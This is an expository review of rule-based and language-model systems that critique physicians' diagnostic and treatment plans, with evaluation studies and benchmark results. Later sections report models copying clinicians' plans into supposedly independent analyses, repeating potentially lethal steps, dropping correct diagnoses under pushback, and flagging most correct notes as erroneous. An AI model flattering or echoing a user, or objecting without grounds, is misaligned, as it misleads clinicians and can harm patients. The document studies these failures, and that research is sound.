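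TraumaTIQ tries to work out the physician's purpose. Abigail Gertner built it at the University of Pennsylvania as an addition to TraumAID, a program that plans the early care of patients with gunshot and stab wounds to the chest and abdomen. Gertner's dissertation proposal, *Critiquing* (1994), describes a study in which expert judges rated the actual care as unacceptable in 14 of 97 cases and TraumAID's plans as unacceptable in 4. The physicians' common errors were risky tests without good reason, missed treatments and delays to urgent steps.

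Gertner objected to simply showing physicians TraumAID's plan because a trauma surgeon has no time to compare two plans, and a surgeon who departs from the displayed plan gets no further help from it. A critiquing system interrupts only when something seems wrong. Staff often need time to fetch equipment or move the patient before they can carry out an order, so the system can raise a problem while the physician can still cancel the order.

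TraumaTIQ works in three stages, which it repeats as new orders and findings arrive:

1. It infers why the physician gave each order. TraumAID keeps a list of the goals that matter for the patient at that moment, such as finding the source of bleeding, and TraumaTIQ uses these goals as context for interpreting the order.
2. It compares the inferred plan with TraumAID's. It looks for missing actions, actions without a justification, poor choices of procedure and actions in the wrong order, then estimates how much each one matters and drops the trivial ones.
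3. It turns the remaining problems into short comments.

Gertner illustrates the aim with an exchange between two physicians. A resident wants a CT scan for a patient who is bleeding heavily from a gunshot wound in the abdomen. The senior physician points out that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information faster, and that the resident should also X-ray the chest in case the bullet travelled upwards. The senior physician has to know what the resident wanted from the scan to suggest the faster test, but the missing chest X-ray is an error regardless of what the resident wanted.

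TraumaTIQ is therefore a comparative critic, but it avoids much of the difficulty that Irandoust describes. Because it compares the plans goal by goal, it can show the physician that a particular order serves its purpose badly, not only that another plan is better.

### How well the critiques matched expert judgement

Van der Lei's team tested HyperCritic on the records of 20 patients, covering 243 visits. Eight physicians, six GPs and two specialists, independently reviewed the same records and wrote comments. They then rated everyone's comments as correct or incorrect, including those that only HyperCritic had made, without knowing that these came from a computer.

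| Who made the comment | 6–8 physicians agreed | 4–5 agreed | 1–3 agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians only | 142 | 74 | 83 | 299 |
| Physicians and HyperCritic | 98 | 34 | 6 | 138 |
| HyperCritic only | 20 | 7 | 4 | 31 |

Of the 260 comments that at least six physicians accepted, HyperCritic made 118, or 45%. It missed the rest largely because it covered so little of the physicians' work. Of the 93 accepted comments on diagnosis that it missed, 80 were outside the area its designers had chosen to cover. At least six physicians accepted 70% of HyperCritic's 169 comments, compared with 55% of the physicians' own. This comparison favours HyperCritic somewhat, since the physicians also commented on matters where opinions differ more. Still, HyperCritic made 20 good comments that all eight physicians had overlooked, which is impressive for a program of this kind.

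The team also scored each reviewer against the majority opinion with an index of merit, defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity is the share of the majority's accepted comments that the reviewer also accepted, and specificity is the share of its rejected comments that the reviewer also rejected. HyperCritic scored 0.74 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.62, ahead of all eight physicians, who ranged from 0.30 to 0.56. The comparison favours HyperCritic because the team had removed comments that were outside its field or depended on free text, and had counted its verdicts towards the majority.

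A test of TraumaTIQ compared its comments on 97 actual management plans with those of three local trauma experts. Gertner's dissertation, *Critiquing* (1996), reports that the program produced 48.3% of the comments that only one expert made and 70.27% of those that two or more made. It was better at finding the errors that experts agreed on, which are presumably the clearer ones. These percentages measure only how many of the experts' comments the program also made, so a program that objected to everything would score 100% on both.

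Expert opinion is an unreliable standard for judging these systems, however, because a system cannot closely match experts who disagree with each other. In the HyperCritic study, agreement among the reviewers had a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

DiscovErr, a more recent system that compares the treatment of type 2 diabetes with a guideline, did better on this point. In *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance*, two diabetes experts agreed, fully or partly, on how correct 171 of its 172 comments were, and both considered 89% of the comments important. Counting partial agreement makes this a looser measure than kappa, and the study did not test whether the two experts would have chosen the same treatment. Experts may also agree more easily when a detailed guideline exists.

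None of these comparisons shows that a critic improves care, since the experts judged comments on treatment that had already taken place.

### Where the systems broke

The most basic problem was a lack of coded data. HyperCritic could use only coded entries, but ELIAS held most of the patient's history as free text. ELIAS also had no codes for treatment without drugs, so HyperCritic could not comment on diet or on the decision to move from diet to medication. ASTI also needed data on whether earlier drugs had worked and whether the patient had tolerated them, which records usually lacked or held only as free text. Its designers added dialog boxes that ask the physician, which solves the problem but adds work during the visit. Other gaps had no such fix. For example, the guideline on stopping smoking advises against hypnosis, but the record had no code for it.

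Even a complete record may not reveal the physician's intention. Before building HyperCritic, van der Lei's group asked a specialist to comment on five patients' records without any other information. The GP who had treated the patients judged 25 of the specialist's 48 comments relevant, 11 partly relevant and 12 irrelevant. The most common reason for a lower rating, given ten times, was that the specialist had misunderstood the GP's intentions. For example, the specialist called some blood tests superfluous, but the patient had asked for them because a relative with high blood pressure had recently died of a rare disease. The specialist also thought the initial dose of a drug was too low, but the GP had prescribed it for a different condition.

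Three other GPs rated the same comments and did not spot these misunderstandings. This casts some doubt on the results for HyperCritic, whose panel also worked from records alone. The physician who knew the patient might have thought some of the 118 accepted comments were wrong.

A critiquing program can also have the relevant fact and fail to weigh it. In another of van der Lei's cases, a 47-year-old man taking captopril for high blood pressure developed a cough. The GP noted that family members had a similar cough, prescribed a cough suppressant and tripled the captopril dose. HyperCritic flagged the size of the increase and a missing kidney test, and suggested that captopril might be causing the cough. Van der Lei presents the cough comment as a failure, since the GP probably knew of the side effect and had recorded a better explanation. HyperCritic would have made the comment even if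 the family's coughs had been coded, because it could not judge whether one finding made another less relevant. The comment still seems reasonable, because a cough in the family does not rule out a side effect and the GP had just raised the dose.

Most of these programs also covered only a narrow part of medicine, mainly treatment. HyperCritic accepted the GP's diagnosis of high blood pressure and only checked for a minimum set of tests. One patient in its evaluation had recently had a severe blow to the head, which can temporarily raise blood pressure, but the program did not link the two because it had no list of possible causes. Leaving the diagnosis unchecked matters because many serious errors begin with a wrong one. Physicians also seem to agree less about critiques of diagnosis. In the study of 48 comments, the panel of GPs broadly accepted 12 of the 17 on how to carry out a treatment,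 but only 3 of the 18 on diagnosis.

Rules take a lot of work to write and maintain. Commercial expert systems of the 1980s typically took 20 to 50 person-years to build, according to a thesis chapter van der Lei wrote with Mark Musen. Adding rules one at a time also makes a program hard to change. XCON, which configured computers for a manufacturer, grew from about 250 rules to more than 3,300, and its developers found redundancy and improvised fixes in it before it was a year old. In CARE, an older medical system, builders would have had to write a single side effect into four separate rules. HyperCritic stores it once and each task looks it up, so a correction takes effect everywhere.

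ASTI's generated rules cut the work further. When the advice on one class of diabetes drugs changed, the team updated the program in a few hours, spent mostly on testing. But generating rules does not prevent mistakes in the recommendations that people enter. The team wrote 2,392 test cases, yet a physician who read the program's recommendations still found errors in three of its six knowledge bases. One knowledge base mishandled certain diabetic patients with kidney failure.

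ASTI's five guidelines all concerned the heart and blood vessels, but GPs treat a much wider range of conditions. John Fox, who worked on a decision-support system for British general practice, estimated that meeting GPs' information needs would take at least a million medical facts.

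## How language models criticise a plan

A language model largely removes the two main limits of rule-based critics. Its training text covers most of medicine, so nobody has to write the facts as rules, and it can read the free-text notes where physicians record much of a patient's history and many of the reasons for their decisions.

### What free text adds and what it costs

Older programs made some bad comments because they missed facts recorded in the notes, such as the family's cough in HyperCritic's captopril case. A language model can read such a remark and soften or drop its comment, but it will still misjudge some physicians' intentions when nobody wrote down the reasons.

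Builders have less control over a language model than over a rule-based system. HyperCritic's builders could correct a stored fact after a bad comment, but a language model has no such facts to correct. It will give a reason for any comment, though that reason may not be what produced the comment. It can also comment differently on the same case from one day to the next, which a rule never does.

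Developers still control the prompt, the written instructions the model receives with the case. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, point out that clinicians can read and audit a prompt before anyone uses it. This helps, but a clinician can predict much less about what the software will do from a prompt than from a rule.

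### From notes to objection in six steps

In the simplest design, a physician pastes a case and a diagnosis into a chat window and asks what is wrong with them. More careful designs split the work into steps. For the invented man with tearing chest pain, whose physician suspects a heart attack and plans to give heparin, they would run as follows:

1. **Collect.** The software gathers the notes, the test results and the physician's plan.
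2. **Analyse.** The model works through the case without using the plan and lists possible diagnoses, among them a heart attack and an aortic dissection.
3. **Compare.** The model reads the plan and looks for differences. The physician has not considered a dissection, in which heparin would be dangerous.
4. **Write.** The model turns the differences that matter into comments, as direct or indirect as the designers have chosen.
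5. **Check.** A second model or ordinary code confirms that the facts in each comment appear in the notes, and removes trivial comments.
6. **Show.** The software displays the comments, either on request or, like the AI Consult tool in Kenyan clinics, by interrupting the clinician.

A critic built this way is comparative, like TraumaTIQ, except that nobody has to write the program that solves the case.

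Comparing two diagnoses is difficult because one disease can have several names and a diagnosis can be more or less specific. Hirosawa and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a list of ten possible diagnoses contained the final one. Physicians found the diagnosis in 825 of 1,176 lists, and GPT-4 missed it in 189 of those, or 23%. A critic that made the same mistake could object to a physician who had named the right disease in other words. The test dates from 2023, and newer models probably do better. Some of the matching is also a matter of judgement, since the two physicians agreed with each other on only 88.8% of the lists.

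Parts of the checking step need no medical knowledge. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks a model to copy out the sentence it objects to, then uses ordinary code to find the closest sentence in the note. The code scores each candidate as 2*M*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two sentences in characters and *M* is the number of matching characters. Identical sentences score 1. This finds the original sentence even when the model has reworded it slightly, and a low best score would suggest that the model had invented the sentence.

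### The Stanford–Microsoft system

The best-documented recent design comes from a team at Stanford University, Microsoft and several US hospitals. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) describe it in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, which cites ATTENDING and the critiquing version of ONCOCIN as similar earlier work. The team wrote a long system prompt for GPT-4 rather than retraining it. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything and that apply throughout the conversation.

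In the version that critiques, the physician first works through a written case and gives three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The physician then pastes the case and these answers into the chat. The prompt tells the model to begin by "conducting your independent analysis" before considering the physician's input. The model lists five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps. The team asked the model for more than the physicians had to supply, to broaden the physicians' thinking.

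The model then merges the two opinions in a table, which the team calls a synthesis. Each row has a candidate diagnosis, a label for who proposed it (the clinician, the AI or both) and a brief critique with the evidence for and against. For the man with chest pain, it might look like this:

| Diagnosis | Proposed by | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Both | Age, abnormal heart tracing | Pain was tearing, and worst at the start |
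| Aortic dissection | AI | Sudden, tearing pain | None on file, but nobody has measured the left arm |
| Inflammation around the heart | Clinician | Chest pain, abnormal heart tracing | Sudden onset |

The labels let the physician find the disagreements quickly. A row marked "AI" is a possibility the physician left out, and a row marked "clinician" is one the model did not list. The model also summarises where the two agree and disagree, and prompts the physician to argue back. On the range from silence to a full answer, this design is at the most revealing end because it shows everything, including the model's own answer. It is still a critic because it also comments on the physician's reasoning.

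In a second version, the physician instead sees the model's analysis before forming an opinion and can ask for the synthesis afterwards. In the trial, physicians scored higher with either version than with conventional resources alone.

The transcripts show several faults:

- In 10% of the cases where the physician went first, the model never displayed the joint analysis.
- The model described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as having a fever. The case said that the patient felt feverish, but the usual US threshold is 100.4 °F (38 °C). The model conceded the point as soon as a physician objected.
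- Different physicians who entered the same case received different diagnostic assessments.
- The physician's own diagnoses leaked into the supposedly independent analysis.

Six of the 70 physicians, all in the group that went first, also departed from the procedure in some cases. Some pasted in the case without their own answers, so the software had no plan to criticise and could only give its own answer.

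Most of these problems arose because a model does not always follow its prompt, and the design had little else to enforce the sequence. If a separate program called the model once for each step, it could stop if there was no plan, detect a missing table, and send only the case for the first analysis so that the physician's view could not influence it. A one-line rule could check a temperature against a threshold. Everett and colleagues call for mechanisms outside the prompt to detect such deviations. The variation between runs is harder to remove, though a program could run the analysis several times and show only the objections that recur.

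### Finding errors in clinical notes

How much such a system helps depends first on whether the model can tell a bad plan from a good one. Researchers usually test this with MEDEC, a collection of 3,848 short clinical texts. Each is either correct or contains one error inserted by a clinically trained annotator. About two thirds of the test texts come from medical exam questions and the rest from real notes at University of Washington hospitals. The model has to decide whether each text contains an error and, if so, find the sentence and correct it.

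*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives an example of a wrong diagnosis in a text. The text says that a patient has aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, after an examination found a double apical impulse, in which the examiner feels two beats instead of one at the tip of the heart. The correct diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. To detect the error, the model has to link the finding to the correct disease, since nothing else in the sentence looks odd.

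Myles and colleagues measured how often models correctly decided whether a text contained an error, and set the results beside those of two doctors from the original MEDEC study:

| | Exam-style texts | Hospital notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, improved prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Grok 4 | 69.4% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
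| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 52.4% | 54.7% |

On the exam-style texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was barely more accurate than flagging every text, which would have been right 52% of the time. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 70.2% overall with the same standard prompt, higher than all four 2025 models.

The improved prompt was written automatically. GPT-5 judged a batch of training texts, and a second copy of GPT-5 then used the mistakes and the correct sentences to rewrite the instructions. The method repeated this many times and kept the prompts that did best on a separate set of texts. The gain of nearly 12 points is larger than most of the gaps between the models, so a score on this benchmark depends on the prompt as well as the model. The training texts were all exam-style, but accuracy rose most on the hospital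 notes, which suggests that the method did more than teach the model the exam format.

MedGuards uses a different method. Two copies of a model judge the note separately, each giving its reasoning and a confidence score. If they disagree, a third copy decides. The best version scored 77.0%, compared with 69.6% for the same model alone. The method raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, from 53.9% to 69.5%.

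These models all date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are a better guide to how hard the task was than to how well current models perform.

### Objections to correct plans

An accuracy figure can hide a model's tendency to object to nearly everything. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, exposed this tendency by testing models on pairs of texts, since most erroneous texts in these benchmarks have a correct version that differs by one sentence. The model judges each text separately and passes a pair only if it flags the wrong version and clears the correct one. Tossing a coin for each text would pass 25% of pairs.

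Researchers tested 15 models that hospitals can run on their own computers, using MEDEC's exam-style texts and three similar test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. Thirteen did worse than random guessing. Gemma 3-4B caught 94.2% of the errors but accepted only 7.2% of the correct texts. The best model, Qwen 3-32B, judged both the correct and the incorrect text correctly in 28.0% of pairs, and wrongly flagged nearly half of the correct texts.

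Many benchmark reports would have missed this because they rank models by F1, a score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. When half the texts contain errors, a model that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.67 but passes no pairs. On the MEDEC texts, the three models with the highest F1 passed the fewest pairs.

A second prompt, which told the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous, did not help much. On at least one test set, seven of the 15 models went from flagging at least 60% of the texts to flagging fewer than 40%. They flagged fewer texts but were not much better at choosing which ones to flag. At least 13 models scored below 25% with either prompt.

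When a model flagged both the correct and the erroneous version of a MEDEC text, it had cited the right sentence in the erroneous version about 70% of the time. In one pair, the texts differ only in whether *Streptococcus pneumoniae* or *Haemophilus influenzae* caused the infection. A model might point to the sentence naming the bacterium in both texts, correctly locating the crucial detail, and still fail to identify which bacterium is correct. Such a model might do better to ask the physician to recheck the sentence than to declare it wrong.

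GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model in the study, passed 42.3% of the MEDEC pairs. Its published scores imply that it caught roughly 60% of the errors and wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the correct texts. Half the benchmark texts contain an error, but far fewer real plans do. On wards like the Swiss ones, where 15% of patients had a diagnostic error, the same rates would produce about 90 correct flags and 210 false alarms per 1,000 patients. About seven in ten flags would be false alarms, and alert fatigue would probably set in quickly.

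That calculation may be too pessimistic. GPT-5 mini was the small version of a 2025 model, and developers can set a critic to object only when the possible harm is serious. Some of the "false" objections may also be correct. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that some newer models could correct poor reference answers when grading open-ended questions in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks that includes MEDEC. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* also reduced false objections by finding similar solved examples for each new text and adding them to the prompt.

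The calculation may also be too optimistic, because injected errors are simpler than real ones. Every error in the paired texts replaces one statement with another, so the texts do not test whether a model notices omissions, such as a scan nobody ordered. Missing or late tests were common among the Swiss errors. Targeted Oncology (2026) also reports on a study in which models handled obvious inconsistencies in cancer notes more reliably than subtle clinical ambiguities.

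### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A model can also reach a sound conclusion by bad reasoning. This is a serious fault in a critic, because the physician reads the reasons for an objection to decide whether to act on it. Suppose the critic rightly objects to heparin for the man with chest pain, but cites a stomach ulcer that he does not have. The physician will check, find no ulcer and probably give the drug.

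The most detailed study of the problem comes from the Mayo Clinic. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (2025), Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions about real cancer notes and write out its reasoning step by step. They developed a classification of errors from 600 responses about breast and pancreatic cancer, then applied it to 822 responses about 24 prostate cancer notes from which they had removed the physicians' assessment and plan. Two annotators looked for the first error in the reasoning.

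GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of its responses. Most of these errors (85.4%) were failures of reasoning rather than comprehension, so about one response in five contained faulty reasoning. The most common faults were anchoring and confirmation bias (not checking whether a piece of information supported the answer). Another category, premature closure, covers appropriate answers that the model reached without enough evidence.

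The paper does not report how many correct answers overall had faulty reasoning behind them, but it shows that faulty reasoning and bad advice often occurred together. Reviewers who did not know which responses contained errors rated 487 treatment and testing recommendations. Those with reasoning errors scored lower for their likely effect on patients and departed from US cancer guidelines more often. The study tested one model, now several generations old, and did not include physicians working on the same cases, though physicians make these mistakes too.

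Newer models write better reasoning, but good reasoning does not guarantee a right answer. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%. The team also graded the written reasoning of 17 models on a scale designed for clinicians, and 91.1% of the samples rated as high quality. The abstract describes reasoning quality and accuracy as decorrelated, but this is an overstatement, because the correlation across models was 0.56. Models that reasoned better tended to be more accurate, with clear exceptions. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.9 out of 10 for its reasoning but scored only 56.4% for accuracy. A well-argued objection from a model is therefore not strong evidence that the objection is right.

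The same study is relevant to the second step of the pipeline, in which the model forms its own opinion before reading the physician's. Each case ran over three rounds with new information. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the last round, partly because later rounds required a more exact diagnosis. Results varied greatly by model, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its early mistakes and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14. A model that rarely corrects itself could easily keep defending its first diagnosis against a physician who had the right one.

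Models can also explain away evidence against their conclusions. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, anchoring rates ranged from 6.9% for DeepSeek R1 to 26.4% for GPT-5.1. In one case, two models settled on a neurological explanation and attributed a contradictory circulation finding to subclavian steal syndrome, in which a narrowed artery near the collarbone diverts blood from the brain to the arm. This was plausible enough that a busy reader might well have accepted it.

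A second model can check the reasoning, but this has weaknesses too. Kenaston and colleagues had three models of the time look for the errors that human annotators had found in GPT-4's responses. The models were reasonably good at noticing that a response was faulty, but poor at identifying the error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the more detailed of two prompting methods, agreed with the annotators on only 44% of the faulty responses. Newer tests check individual steps of the reasoning. *MedPRMBench* (2026) inserts 14 types of error into chains of medical reasoning and pairs each altered chain with the original, so it can detect a checker that objects to everything.

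### Assigning a model to object

Several teams have assigned one model to argue against a diagnosis, as a devil's advocate would, because a group of models, like a group of people, may agree too readily. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) had models act out a clinical discussion of 16 case reports to try to counter such biases. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) adds a "catfish" model to disrupt agreement among the others.

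A model told to object will object whether or not anything is wrong. To address this, the prompt in *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) requires the devil's advocate to challenge every proposed diagnosis, but allows it to vote to remove one only if it can give a specific counterargument from the clinical note. If the evidence is strong, it must vote to keep the diagnosis.

*Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) limits when models debate a diagnosis. A judge model first labels each diagnosis as confident, ambiguous or incorrect, and lists the points that need debate. An "angel" model then collects the findings that support the diagnosis, and a "devil" model looks for contrary evidence, logical errors and overlooked alternatives. The judge then keeps, changes or discards the diagnosis. This saves effort on clear cases, but a diagnosis that the judge wrongly labels as confident may never be challenged.

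*AI Consilium* (2026), the largest simulation in this group, used 300 solved cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Models played different specialists, gave separate opinions, discussed the case and wrote a joint report. The joint report scored higher than the lead specialist's first opinion on all five criteria, with the largest gains in setting priorities, sticking to the facts and coherent reasoning. The choice of model affected quality more than the report's format did. Another language model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, did the scoring, so the gains are in that model's ratings of the reports.

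That comparison does not isolate the effect of an assigned opponent, since the joint report also drew on more opinions and had a second chance. MedGuards has the same ambiguity, because a second vote helps even without any debate. The MEDEC results also give some reason to doubt that elaborate teams are necessary. A single call to GPT-5 with a well-tuned prompt scored 78.5%, slightly above the 77.0% that MedGuards reached with several calls to a different model.

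In these designs, the devil's advocate criticises another model's diagnosis. Giving it a physician's diagnosis instead would require few other changes to the software. The physician's response would be harder to predict than a model's, because embarrassment may make the physician reluctant to drop a diagnosis.

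## How the clinician's plan sways the model

A model that critiques a clinician's plan has to read it, and this can bias its output toward that plan. A language model chooses each word based on all the text it has received, so a plan in the prompt can influence everything the model writes, including a section headed "independent analysis". If the model received only the notes on the man with tearing chest pain, it might list a heart attack, an aortic dissection and a clot in the lung. If it also received the physician's own list (heart attack, angina, inflammation around the heart), it might return those three and leave out the dissection. The physician would see that the two lists match and would probably give the heparin with more confidence.

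### Steering, flattery and honest agreement

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, call this content steering: the model takes up the clinician's diagnoses or next steps and presents them as its own independent analysis. Some overlap would occur anyway, so they measure steering as a difference:

steering = (share of the clinician's items on the model's list after it reads the plan) − (the same share when it sees only the case).

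If a model names two of a clinician's five diagnoses without seeing the clinician's plan and four after reading it, steering is 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points. The measure does not depend on whether the clinician was right, so steering can make the model's list of diagnoses better or worse.

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to please their users, is a related problem. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) divides it into agreement and praise. Agreement with a user's claim is genuine if the claim is correct, and sycophantic if the claim is wrong and the model answers the question correctly under a neutral prompt. Praise is flattery of the user, whatever the answer. A model that calls a user brilliant and confirms that 18 − 12 = 5 shows both kinds of sycophancy.

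The team then averaged a model's internal activations over examples with each behaviour and over examples without it, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model was answering. This made the chosen behaviour more or less common and left the other two almost unchanged. Training a model to stop flattering people may therefore do little to change how often it agrees with them, and a critic with a neutral tone could still be copying the physician.

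Steering is also harder to spot than open agreement. A physician can discount an explicit "I agree with you," but when the model copies the physician's diagnosis into its own list, the diagnosis looks like independent support.

### Overlap in the Stanford–Microsoft trial

The first evidence came from the trial of the Stanford–Microsoft system, when the facilitator noticed that the model's analysis often resembled what the physician had just pasted in. Everett and colleagues then compared 29 encounters in which the model gave its analysis first with 29 in which it went second, all from the same two written cases. For the model-first encounters, they checked the model's answers against those of physicians from the other group, which the model had never seen, so the overlap there shows how often the two would agree by coincidence.

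The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 1 of 29 encounters (3%) when the model went first and in 14 (48%) when it went second. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The prompt told the model to analyse the case first, but this can only control the order in which it writes, and when it went second it had already received the physician's plan. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites an earlier test in which telling GPT-4 and Gemini to ignore a suggested number also did not fully remove its influence.

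The analysis was small, covered two of the trial's six cases, and was not planned in advance. It could not show whether the copying made the model's list better or worse.

### Expert and misleading plans

Lopez and colleagues set out to answer that question. They took 61 difficult hospital cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026, and cut each one off before the discussion. They tested 21 settings of eight models, where a setting is a model at a given level of reasoning (how much working it does before it answers). Each setting handled every case 20 times under three conditions:

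- The model saw the case alone.
- It also saw an expert plan, with the diagnoses and next steps from the published discussion. The correct diagnosis was always on the list.
- It also saw a misleading plan, with the correct diagnosis deleted and the next steps replaced by ones an inexperienced clinician might choose.

In one case the correct diagnosis was pernicious anaemia, in which the body cannot absorb vitamin B12. The expert plan included this diagnosis and a B12 test. The misleading plan listed the same diagnoses except pernicious anaemia, and included high-dose steroids, antibiotics, iron tablets and a full-body scan. In every condition the prompt contained instructions for the model to do its own analysis and, when a plan was present, not to mimic the clinician.

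Models still adopted much of the expert plan. The share of runs in which a model's list contained at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The effect varied widely by model, ranging for next steps from 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 53 for GPT-4o.

Expert plans raised the share of runs in which the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the model's list by 20.4 points on average, with a significant gain in all 21 settings. Misleading plans lowered it by 5.4 points on average, significantly in 14 settings. Selected models show how wide the range was:

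| Setting | Case alone | With expert plan | With misleading plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost none. But the misleading plans were a fairly gentle test, because they only left out the right answer and did not argue for a wrong one.

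Some models may also have resisted misleading plans because the published cases were in their training data. Lopez and colleagues report that no model did significantly better on cases from before its training cutoff, but their supplementary figures show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. On older cases, a misleading plan made no real difference to its score (74.8% alone, 75.8% with the plan). On newer cases, its score fell from 66.0% to 58.5%. A hospital's patients are always new cases, so the results on newer cases are probably the better guide.

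The most worrying result comes from plans that real physicians wrote. Lopez and colleagues reused 92 submissions from the Stanford–Microsoft project, and in 25 of them the physician had missed the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 482 of 500 runs when it read only the case, and in 306 of 500 when it also read the physician's flawed plan. Nearly all of the loss came from one case, which nine physicians had missed. GPT-4o listed that diagnosis in 162 of 180 runs without the physicians' plans and in 4 of 180 with them, so a critic that read the plan first would almost never have pointed out the missed diagnosis in that case.

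### How much of the expert gain is echo

The 20.4-point gain does not show that physicians and models reason better together. The correct diagnosis was on every expert list, so a program that copied the list would score 100%. A model can also add the clinician's diagnoses to its own without dropping any. This can raise the score if the clinician is right and does not lower it if the clinician is wrong, which may be why the average gain is much larger than the average loss.

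Copying probably explains only part of the effect of expert plans. They also raised the share of runs in which the model listed the correct diagnosis first, again in all 21 settings, and the model had to pick that diagnosis out from several candidates to rank it first. Models are generally better at recognising a diagnosis than at producing one. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested seven models on 1,035 cases and found an average accuracy of 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without, though options also allow lucky guesses. Lopez and colleagues say that their design cannot distinguish copying from better reasoning.

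The distinction matters less for a critic than it seems, because in both cases the clinician had already thought of the correct diagnosis and the model could at most improve the ranking. The results with misleading plans are much more relevant to a critic's purpose.

### Repeating harmful steps

The misleading plans contained 246 next steps that clinicians judged capable of causing harm, using a World Health Organization scale. The table gives the share that models repeated as part of their own plan in at least one of 20 runs:

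| Possible harm | Steps | Average of 21 settings | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

Most models repeated fewer of the clinician's steps as the steps became more dangerous, so they were not copying blindly. GPT-4o came close to doing so, repeating 21 of the 27 steps that could have killed the patient.

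These rates overstate how much the plan sways a model, because they include steps that the model would sometimes have proposed without seeing it. Seeing the plan raised Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps by about half a point at most, compared with 34 points for GPT-4o, so Gemini's 39% for mild harm mostly reflects steps it also proposes without the plan. The rates also count any step that appears in at least one of 20 runs, so a physician who asks once would see fewer of these steps than the table suggests.

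### When the physician argues back

Lopez and colleagues also tested how the models respond when a clinician openly disagrees. They asked each model to pick a single final diagnosis. If the model was wrong, they presented a clinician's argument for the correct diagnosis. If it was right, they presented an argument for a plausible wrong one. A good critic would change its answer often in the first case and seldom in the second.

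| Setting | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The ratio of the two columns indicates how strongly a model's switch to the physician's answer suggests that the physician is right. If the two disagree and each is equally likely to be right, a switch by GPT-4o raises the probability that the physician is right from 50% to 100/(100 + 97), or 51%, so its agreement is almost no evidence. A switch by GPT-5 with reasoning raises the probability to roughly 80%. These estimates are rough because the two columns come from different runs and a model's mistakes cluster in the harder cases.

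The models that keep their diagnosis when challenged seem to be the better critics, because a physician can overrule an unfounded objection but can't act on a warning the model has withdrawn. However, GPT-5 with reasoning kept its wrong diagnosis almost three times out of four when presented with a correct argument, and physicians would soon learn to ignore a critic like that.

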